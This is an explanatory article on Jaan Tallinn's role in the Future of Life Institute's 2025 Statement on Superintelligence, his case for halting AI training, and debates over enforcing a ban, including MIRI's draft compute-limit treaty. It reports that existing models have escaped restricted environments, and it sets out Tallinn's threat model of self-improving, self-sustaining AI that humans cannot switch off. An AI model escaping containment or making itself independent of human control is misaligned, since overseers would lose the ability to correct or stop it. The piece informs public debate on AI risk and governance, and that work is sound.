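# Jaan Tallinn and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

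## The October 2025 statement and Tallinn's part in it

The Statement on Superintelligence is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 22 October 2025. Apart from a short preamble, it is a single sentence. Its signatories want to ban the development of AI that far outstrips human abilities until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. FLI is a non-profit that has campaigned on the risks of powerful technologies, especially AI, since 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor best known for helping to build Skype, co-founded it. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would be among the firms subject to such a ban.

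Tallinn earned a degree in theoretical physics from the University of Tartu in 1996, with a thesis on interstellar travel by warping space-time, according to the Faraday Institute's profile *Jaan Tallinn*. He co-founded Bluemoon, which made the computer game SkyRoads, and was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa. Much of his later work concerns existential risk, the danger of events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge with Huw Price and Martin Rees, according to the centre's page *Jaan Tallinn*. He also co-founded FLI with Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark.

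Superintelligence, the target of the statement, does not exist yet. Companies produce AI models by training them, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. This is a long computation, usually run on thousands of specialised chips. People can keep using a finished model without training it further, so a halt to training would not switch off the models already in service. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at its time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but is far behind now.

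### The text, clause by clause

In the preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grants that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, but objects to many leading AI companies' stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade. Its concerns range from people losing their economic role and civil liberties to possible human extinction. FLI says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A view is common knowledge when everyone knows it is widely held and knows that others know this too. A researcher may fear superintelligence and suspect that colleagues do too, but keep quiet so as not to stand alone. A public list of names weakens that reason for silence, which is why it matters so much who signed.

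The signatories demand "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Because the ban covers development, a company that built such a system and never released it would still have broken it. But the statement does not define when development begins, which could be with the training of a particular model or with the research before it. Developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it after training, so somebody would have to judge in advance which training runs to forbid. The statement also does not specify to whom it is addressed or how the ban would be enforced. Beatrice Nolan's *Fortune* article *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (2025) described the letter as a call on the leading AI labs to halt their pursuit of superintelligence. That is a natural reading, but "prohibition" suggests a law, which would have to come from governments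 rather than companies.

The statement then says the prohibition should be "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Taken literally, this means the ban can't end until both are met, but nobody is obliged to end it then. Someone who expects superintelligence to be safe in thirty years and someone who hopes it is never built can therefore both sign.

The first condition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories leave open how broad the consensus must be, which scientists it must include, and who would measure it. The word "will" makes the consensus a forecast about real developers, who have deadlines and competitors. Scientists could agree that superintelligence *can* technically be built safely and still doubt that it *will* be. The 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration, a broader set of principles from FLI's allies that appears on the campaign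 site *Say No To Reckless AI*, makes almost the same demand in weaker terms, with "can" in place of "will" and a plain "until" in place of "not lifted before".

The second condition, "strong public buy-in", is the vaguest part of the statement. It could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a run of opinion polls, in one country or in all of them. FLI released a poll of Americans alongside the statement, but the text does not make polling the test. The condition does mean that the ban could stay in place if the public did not want superintelligence, even if every expert were satisfied that it was safe.

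The definition of superintelligence matters more than any of these gaps because it determines what the ban covers, and FLI has published two. The preamble defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Chase Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". This second version omits "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". A system might beat every human at mathematics, programming, law and medical diagnosis but be unable to run a long project without going off course. If those strengths make up more than half of cognitive work, the system is superintelligent under the press release's definition but not under the preamble's. The looser definition would therefore apply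 the ban earlier, to systems closer to those that companies already sell.

Reporters used the term even more loosely. Nolan wrote of AI that outperforms "the entirety of humanity", which seems to mean all people combined, a far higher bar than outperforming each person individually. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) treated the target as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that performs many tasks better than humans, a lower bar. The preamble's definition has the strongest claim to authority because it appeared above the sentence that people signed.

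Even supporters disagreed about what to call the demand. In the same press release, Tegmark said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because a rule that forbids a product until its makers meet a safety standard is a ban for as long as nobody can meet the standard. But Russell's description covers only the first condition, safety, and leaves out public buy-in.

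### Launch and signatures

The statement drew attention mainly for the mixture of people behind it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's AI systems, signed, and so did Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other names in the press release include:

- Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff
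- Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland
- the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI
- Prince Harry and Meghan, the musician will.i.am and the actor Stephen Fry
- the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson

Jeffrey Dastin's Reuters article, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, led with Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Dastin saw their support as a possible sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right, and noted that many in the industry and the US government had opposed earlier calls for a pause. SiliconANGLE reported that the first signatories included two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

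The number of signatories grew quickly. Nolan's article, from the morning of the launch, gives more than 1,000, and by that evening FLI was announcing over 15,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the figure above 50,000. FLI's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, from about the end of October, gives "almost 65,000" in its text. By then the number of Nobel laureates had risen from five to eight.

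After that the record is confusing, because FLI has published two very different totals. The statement's own site gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's list of its open letters gives 134,015. The larger figure is the latest that can be dated, since the list also has an entry from 24 March 2026 and so showed that total on or after that day. FLI does not explain the gap of more than 62,000, and the Ekō signatures are far too few to account for it. The most likely reason is timing, since 71,390 is what one would expect soon after the newsletter, and 134,015 would be a later count. The larger number may already have been out of date in March 2026, because an earlier version of the list, without that month's entry, has the same figure.

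The statement launched on 22 October 2025, as the news coverage and FLI's newsletter confirm. However, FLI's list dates it to 22 September 2025, and the press release now carries the date 27 March 2026.

FLI checks each published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review it. It reserves the word "verified" for people it has contacted directly or who have declared their support in public. These checks make it likely that most of the signatories are real people, but they don't make a self-selected group representative. A large total is therefore poor evidence for the "strong public buy-in" in the second condition. It is better evidence for the preamble's claim that opposition among experts and public figures is wide and no longer private.

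### What Tallinn did

Tallinn is linked to the statement through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which produced it. He co-founded FLI, and Dastin's report names him and Elon Musk as its early supporters. FLI's biography *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a member of its board of directors, and FLI's *Our people* shows a board of five, all of them founders.

Tallinn gave his own account in an April 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold*. When Hsu asked about his organisation's earlier call for a pause, Tallinn said that FLI had taken part in several open letters and had initiated two, the 2023 pause letter and the superintelligence statement. He said "we" throughout, which puts him on the side of the organisers, but he did not say who drafted the statement or what he personally contributed. He summed it up as a demand for wide buy-in from society and scientists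 before anyone rushes to develop AI "that we likely would lose control of". This summary is milder than the text. It omits the word "prohibition" and describes something closer to consent than to a consensus that the work will be safe.

There is little other evidence of Tallinn's involvement. The press release quotes Tegmark and Aguirre for FLI and eleven other supporters, but not Tallinn. Dastin and SiliconANGLE both mention him to explain what FLI is, but neither lists him as a signatory. FLI's newsletter on the statement does not mention him. None of this proves that he did not sign. Each of these accounts names only a few famous people out of thousands of signatories, and it would be odd for a director to withhold his name from his own institute's flagship letter. Still, his signature is inferred rather than documented, as is any part he took in promoting the launch. The evidence does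 show that he helped to found the body that wrote and circulated the statement, that he sits on its board, and that six months later he spoke of the statement as its work and, by his "we", partly as his own.

### The two letters of 2023

Tallinn's name is easier to find on two earlier appeals. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4. According to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*, it called on all AI labs to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 31,810 people signed. A blog's copy of the names, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), lists Tallinn tenth. The blog is a weak source, but the listing fits with everything else about his role.

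The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement differ in almost all their terms. In the letter, FLI addressed the labs, used an existing model as the yardstick and set a time period, so anyone could have checked whether a lab complied. The 2025 statement has no addressee or end date, and its yardstick is a kind of AI that nobody has built. Its demand is more modest in that a company could keep training frontier models as long as none of that work counted as developing superintelligence. But it is also much more severe, because the prohibition could last forever, while the pause could have ended after six months.

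Tallinn told Hsu that FLI had debated internally why the pause should last six months. One aim was to give society some time to react to GPT-4 and ChatGPT. But part of the reason for a deadline, he said, was to make it "very legible" that no pause is feasible without government intervention. On this account, the letter was partly a test that FLI expected the labs to fail. Tallinn was speaking three years later, when he already knew the result, so his account calls for some caution. The result itself is not in dispute, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. If FLI drew the lesson Tallinn describes, the move from a request to labs in 2023 to a "prohibition" in 2025 follows naturally.

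The second appeal came in May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, a separate non-profit on whose board Tallinn also sits. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Tallinn's signature on this one is on record. The Center for AI Safety (2023) lists him under "Other Notable Figures" as co-founder of Skype. The next entry is Adam D'Angelo, who could sign while on the board of OpenAI because the statement didn't commit anyone to stopping anything.

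FLI borrowed the form of that appeal in 2025. Both preambles contain the words "the succinct statement below aims to", and their aims are close. The Center for AI Safety wanted to overcome the difficulty of voicing concern about the gravest risks, and FLI wanted to create common knowledge. But FLI's statement makes a demand, while the earlier one only set a priority. Tallinn has since gone further than the 2025 demand. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reported from a BBC interview that in December 2026 he called for a moratorium on training any further AI models while the existing ones stay in use.

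## Why Tallinn wants AI development stopped

Tallinn gave the fullest account of his reasons in a conversation with Hsu in late April 2026, about seven months before the BBC interview. He first cautioned that nobody knows how the future will unfold. He then argued that current pressures lead toward self-sustaining AI, meaning AI that can improve itself and build and maintain its own infrastructure without human help.

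### The argument in four steps

His remarks are scattered over a long interview, but they fit together like this:

1. AI feeds back into the making of AI. Developers already use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, to build the tools for training the next model. Tallinn had heard that chip designers rely more and more on AI as well. A process that raises its own speed grows exponentially, he said, as a virus does when each infection causes more. This loop is known as recursive self-improvement. He thinks it could eventually tighten until AI in a data centre improves itself without waiting for new chips.

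2. Competition rewards companies for taking humans out of the loop. The leading developers need to show the best model quickly to keep revenue and investment coming, so they have every reason to put each model to work on its successor. As the models get faster, people become the slow part of the process.

3. The result could be self-sustaining AI. If robots build the data centres, and other robots protect them, AI no longer depends on people for power, chips or repairs.

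4. Nobody could then switch it off, and it would have no need of humans. People can unplug today's AI only because it can't keep itself running. Tallinn's comparison is with COVID, which is still circulating after everything governments did to stop it. Humans don't trade with ants or rabbits, because they need nothing from them, and he expects a capable enough AI to have as little use for the human economy. Many species have already died out because humans had other priorities.

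Hsu asked Tallinn how he would explain self-improvement to a political leader who thinks of AI as a product that people can shut off. Tallinn suggested picturing a company instead of a machine. In his example, an AI company automates its jobs one by one and dismisses the people who did them, ending with its chief executive. It then has no human staff but goes on developing AI as before. The example works because managers make every decision for ordinary commercial reasons, and no AI has to rebel or escape.

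A company without staff would not yet be self-sustaining AI, because it would still buy electricity and chips from people, and a court could still freeze its bank account. To explain how AI could become self-sustaining, Tallinn described an economy turning towards AI as its main customer. In this story, data centres outbid farms for land, because AI doesn't need agriculture or healthcare. People who lose their jobs matter less to the economy, so businesses have even less reason to serve them. He called the story "probably not very likely", since it has many steps and every added detail lowers the odds, and said he tells it because it is easy to follow. He also allowed for a shortcut outside the economy. He claims that some route to self-sustaining AI exists, without committing to a particular one.

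Tallinn doubts that developers will build an AI that doesn't need humans but still looks after them. He said AI is "grown" rather than built, so developers find out what a new model is like by testing it once it exists. He added that people keep AI in check today mostly by relying on its lack of certain abilities, which it is steadily gaining. He also said that existing models have already escaped from restricted environments meant to contain them. The last step of his argument, from an AI that doesn't need humans to one that lets them die, therefore depends on safety research failing to catch up, and his spending figures are meant to show why it might fail.

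### How likely and how soon

Tallinn put spending on AI infrastructure, including energy, at roughly $1 trillion a year and spending on safety research at less than $1 billion, a ratio of more than 1,000 to 1. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the trillion pays for data centres that serve customers as well as for training, and safety researchers need far fewer buildings and chips. Tallinn also said the safety figure depends on what one counts. But even if only a tenth of the trillion went into making models more capable, the ratio would still be above 100 to 1.

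Tallinn told a second interviewer on Hsu's podcast that the weakest claim he could make about timing was "years, not decades". He qualified this with "probably" and said he was not 90% sure of any of his claims. He mostly defers to *AI 2027*, a forecast of very fast AI progress that he supported. He said the transformer, the design behind today's language models, might not be enough to get there, though he would bet that it is.

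Asked for his "p(doom)", the probability he gives to an AI catastrophe, Tallinn declined to name one because he doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. His best-known number, 80%, applies to a hypothetical world in which he gave up working on AI risk and spent his time dancing. In that world, he said, "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something". He presumably thinks the actual world is somewhat safer, but not very much safer unless he believes his own efforts make an enormous difference. He offered no calculation behind the 80%, so it is better read as a measure of his alarm than as an estimate that anyone could check.

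Tallinn did give some reason for hope that an AI only just able to sustain itself or do massive damage may have an incentive to try before anyone builds a superintelligence that nobody can resist. Events might then go very differently from what people expect based on arguments about an all-powerful system.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Most of this argument concerns things that haven't happened, but researchers can now measure the first step. The most detailed attempt is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as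 before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

The measured speed-up depends on the method. METR used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the tests give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which are easier to automate than the messier parts of research.

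The cause of the acceleration matters more to Tallinn's argument than its size. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026) disputes that share in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Research needs people (or AI) to come up with ideas and computing power to test them. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times the labour alone would make research about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both would make it ten times as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. When Tadepalli counts that extra computing power separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If this is right, the feedback loop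 is real but needs a growing supply of chips and electricity, which companies can't expand as fast as they can copy software.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same assessment. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Overall progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so for the total to double, the algorithms alone must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, which means squaring that number, so researchers would have to be working four to nine times as fast. Because the easy ideas are found first, Cotra settles on a current speedup of roughly ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report. If the acceleration compounds, a naive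 extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

By Cotra's numbers, making every researcher ten times as fast only doubles the pace of progress, which is a reason to doubt that the loop will run away. It will do so only if each gain in AI ability speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tallinn's comparison with a virus is open to the same doubt, because an epidemic grows exponentially only until it starts running out of people to infect. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted material it saw had several plausible interpretations.

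Acceleration is also not dangerous by itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at its own lab. Some components of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Yet by late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because Kavukcuoglu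 was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and such help can be valuable in many places without shortening the whole process much. Things may also have changed in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken more freely while promoting a run of new models than the lab did in a safety report.

All this is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research in at least one leading company, which is more than Tallinn could have shown in April. It is not yet evidence of the exponential growth he describes, which would require the speed-up itself to keep increasing.

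### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed alternative to forecasts like Tallinn's in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. After a method is invented, other people must turn it into products, and organisations must change how they work to use them. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them.

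Narayanan and Kapoor deny Tallinn's second step, that competition rewards companies for removing humans. They think companies often have commercial reasons to keep people in charge, because an AI system that nobody supervises makes expensive mistakes for which its owner is liable. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. On this view, the company in Tallinn's example would stop automating well before it replaced its chief executive, or would lose out to a rival that stopped.

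This objection is weakest at AI companies. A developer can use its own model the day it is ready, without persuading a customer, and can often check the results by running a test. Anthropic's experience suggests that adoption there takes months rather than decades. The objection is much stronger for the next step, self-sustaining AI, which would need mines, chip factories and power stations. Machines there have to work reliably in the physical world, and owners and regulators have a say. We can't tell from faster progress on well-defined tasks how soon any of these could run without people. METR's findings also don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never claimed that AI capabilities would grow slowly, only that their effects would.

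Tallinn can answer that economic pressure will wear down the resistance, or that a clever enough AI will find a way around it. Either might be true, but a forecast of "the next few years" is right only if one of them happens quickly, and that is the part of his case with the least evidence.

### Four players and a change of strategy

If competition drives the process, then someone outside the competition has to stop it. Tallinn described the situation to Hsu as a game with four players:

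- The AI companies, which "don't really have much free will". One that slows down alone merely drops out of the race while the others carry on. Tallinn said that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, once hoped to build a comfortable lead and then spend it on safety, but the arrival of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left nobody with a lead to spend.
- The US government, the most powerful of the four. It is deeply conflicted, because nearly all its economic and competitive advantage comes from those same companies.
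- The Chinese government, whose public statements he finds reasonable. He doesn't know what lies behind them, and called it "a bit of a joker".
- The rest of the world, which is "asleep at the wheel".

Tallinn believes that other countries don't understand that the US and China, or the companies, are about to decide their future. He thinks these countries could bargain hard if they did, since they have the vast majority of the world's people and economic resources. He is right about the people but overstates their share of resources, as the US and China together produce roughly two-fifths of the world's output. He would like these countries to be as alert as Denmark was when the US threatened to annex Greenland.

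Tallinn has directed his efforts at whoever seemed able to act. He became involved in about 2009, after reading essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and supported the few small groups working on the risks of AI. He then tried to make the subject respectable in universities, and later lobbied legislators, both directly and through the Future of Life Institute. The lobbying "hasn't gone far with this US administration", he said. He is now turning to the public, hoping that popular demand for rules will make it easier for politicians to pass them.

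Tallinn thinks the obstacle is that people dislike AI but don't think about it much. He observed that most people in the West say AI is bad when asked about it, but don't mention it when asked what is bad. Some campaigners would respond by talking about jobs, which worry far more people than extinction does. Tallinn thinks they should instead say what they are actually afraid of, because solving related problems wouldn't remove the main one. He puts more faith in demonstrations that let people see what the latest models can do. He also wants a broader coalition, since the people who first worried about AI risk tend to be far from typical. The mixed list of signatories to the October 2025 statement looks like an attempt to build one.

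### The call to stop training

Tallinn made this case in an interview with the BBC programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, and the BBC reported his remarks on 5 December 2026. He said no government had realised what would happen in the next few years unless it acted. Reports differ on how certain he was that humanity would die out. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, writes that Tallinn "expects" this within a few years unless people keep control of AI. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026) reports only that he warned it "could" happen. The milder version fits better with the uncertainty he expressed in April.

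In April, Tallinn described a good future as one where humanity would "slow down a lot" and use the AI tools it already has. By December, he wanted development to stop. He said AI capabilities are growing exponentially because AI is helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop." All the accounts agree that he asked governments for a temporary halt to the training of new models. Existing models could stay in use while people develop safeguards and study the risks of more advanced systems.

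| | What would stop | Who would act | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs | At least six months |
| Statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | At least until there is scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in |
| Tallinn's moratorium, 2026 | Training of new AI models | Governments | Temporarily, with no stated end date |

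The moratorium has the widest scope of the three, and it follows more directly from Tallinn's argument than the 2025 prohibition does. The prohibition lets companies train models short of superintelligence, but if Tallinn is right about the feedback loop, those models would do most of the work of building superintelligence. Halting all training would interrupt the loop long before that point.

According to Dina, the BBC also noted two common replies. One is that the biggest developers want rules to protect their lead, and the other is that stark predictions advertise the product. Neither addresses Tallinn's reasoning, but the suspicion isn't baseless. A halt that left existing models in service would keep newcomers from catching up. Tallinn said in the April interview that company leaders benefit from admitting the danger because talented researchers take them more seriously, although he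 is confident that many of them mean it.

It is harder to say how much the moratorium would stop. Models already in use could still suggest better algorithms and chip designs. Researchers could save up those ideas, and the first models trained after the halt might then be a sudden leap ahead. Much depends on whether "training" includes the small experimental runs researchers use to test new methods. Tadepalli's analysis implies that these runs should be restricted, since even good ideas take computing power to test. A rule that covered only the large final runs would let much of the research continue. Tallinn doesn't specify in his published remarks which he has in mind.

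## Whether a ban on superintelligence could work

Dean Ball made the fullest case against the October 2025 statement. He had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was then a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Ball accepts that some AI systems could be dangerous enough to need regulation, but he doubts that anyone could turn the one-sentence statement into law without stopping useful research or giving some authority far too much power.

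### Ball's objection and the replies

The argument began on X, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, recorded it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that unless the whole world joined a ban, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and he feared the global body needed to prevent this. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

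Krishnan's description is hard to reconcile with his view that even human-level AI is not coming soon. As Mowshowitz pointed out, if Krishnan is right about the timeline, a ban on something far stronger would stop nothing for years. But that is true only if regulators could tell which projects might lead to superintelligence. If they couldn't, they would have to ban more than that to be safe, including ordinary models.

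Ball objected most to the phrase "until proven safe," though it looks like a concession. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he couldn't see how existing research would continue under this condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of *AI 2027*, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

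Ball explained his position in a later debate with Max Tegmark, FLI's president, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He argued that researchers can find out whether a superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of one and testing them under tight restrictions, not by speculating. If the ban forbids that work, nobody can meet the condition for lifting it. If the ban exempts an approved group, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". A permanent ban would not need such an exemption.

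Some supporters replied that Ball was asking for the plan too early. The writer Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people first need to know that others share their aim and can then work out how to achieve it. He also asked why the policy Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Kokotajlo agreed that the statement wasn't a detailed proposal, and Mowshowitz valued it for creating common knowledge. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters could call for a ban before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate.

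The comparison with child labour bans shows that it is reasonable to campaign for a principle before drafting the law, but not that a workable law exists. An inspector can recognise a child in a factory and send the child home, whereas enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require identifying a superintelligent system while it was still being developed.

In the debate, Tegmark suggested that a law could avoid the problem of definition by listing the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Companies would then have to show independent experts that their systems won't cause these harms. He pointed to nuclear power, where a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it may start building. Stuart Russell similarly described the statement as a safety requirement rather than a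 ban in the usual sense.

Tegmark also cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 worldwide. Very few were in the United States because the American regulator refused to approve the drug, which supports his argument better than the figure he gave.

Ball replied that aviation regulators check specific claims about engines and other parts rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash, and that nobody yet knows what the equivalent claims would be for a general-purpose AI. He also expects an AI regulator to drift from its original purpose. He wouldn't worry much if the nine Supreme Court justices had to vote only on whether a new model would take over the world. But he thinks a panel that could also consider jobs might block a very beneficial model,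 because the industries it threatened would lobby for a veto.

Tegmark's proposal also differs from the statement he signed, and Ball noted in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself. A safety licence would not require the public buy-in that the statement calls for. In the lightest version Tegmark described, a company would make its safety case before launching a model, whereas the statement would prohibit developing it. If the danger is the one Tallinn describes, an AI that improves itself inside a data centre, it could arise before the company applied for a licence. Nuclear reactor licensing is a better precedent, since permission comes before construction. But engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and AI developers have no comparable way to estimate risk.

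The host, Liron Shapira, thought the disagreement came down entirely to how likely each man considered catastrophe. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% without regulation. This gap accounts for much of the disagreement, but Ball has also changed his mind when shown how AI could cause a particular harm. He opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, then supported a narrower one in 2025 after concluding from OpenAI's o1 model that AI able to reason step by step could help somebody make a virus. He has seen no equally clear path to extinction. If he did, he would presumably still fear a global cartel, but less than he feared extinction.

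### What a treaty would contain

The most detailed answer to Ball comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty as an example of what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which other countries could join later.

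The treaty avoids defining superintelligence. It limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors check that they use only permitted methods.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission.

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid training a comparable model in the same way. The 2023 pause letter set its ceiling at GPT-4, which took around 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to outside estimates. The treaty's ceiling is therefore about a twentieth of the letter's, and it would last for decades if necessary instead of six months. The margin is this wide because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous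 model.

To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. They would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones.

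A cluster at the 16-chip limit, with H100s running at half their top speed, would need roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster is a slow way to break the main rule. But the same cluster could pass 10^22 operations in about a week, so the middle tier depends on developers reporting themselves or on somebody informing on them.

Limits on chips would weaken with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and eventually people could train dangerous models on home computers. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, with exemptions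 for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, which is few enough for governments to interview them.

As Ball predicted, the treaty needs a powerful international authority and stops a good deal of research. An important difference is that, at first, no approved group would be building superintelligence while everyone else was banned from doing so. However, one suggested condition for ending the halt is a globally monitored development project, which seems very similar to Ball's cartel, though better supervised. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence.

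Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government has the political will to sign their treaty, so they also propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures. Inspections can reveal secret cheating but can't stop a country that cheats openly. To stop such a country, the treaty relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, on other countries disrupting the project by other means. A country that left the treaty could resume training quickly because the chips would still exist. The treaty also depends on AI progress continuing to need huge numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues think it would be enough if governments adopted it soon, but they can't say how long it would hold.

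Timing may be the most serious problem. Scher and colleagues want training to stop before any model can substantially automate AI development. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which requires more intrusive inspections. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that such a model may be close. Tallinn's training moratorium has the same timing problem.

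On Hsu's podcast in April 2026, an interviewer asked Tallinn what he thought of MIRI's push for a treaty. He neither endorsed the draft nor criticised its terms, so it is unclear whether he would accept its ban on research or its low limit on training. He said the main thing missing is awareness in other countries of how much trouble everyone is in because of a race happening mostly in the US, and that treaties would be easier to make if they realised this. He was encouraged that people outside the US had contacted him that day about Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

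### Whether China would take part

A halt in one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

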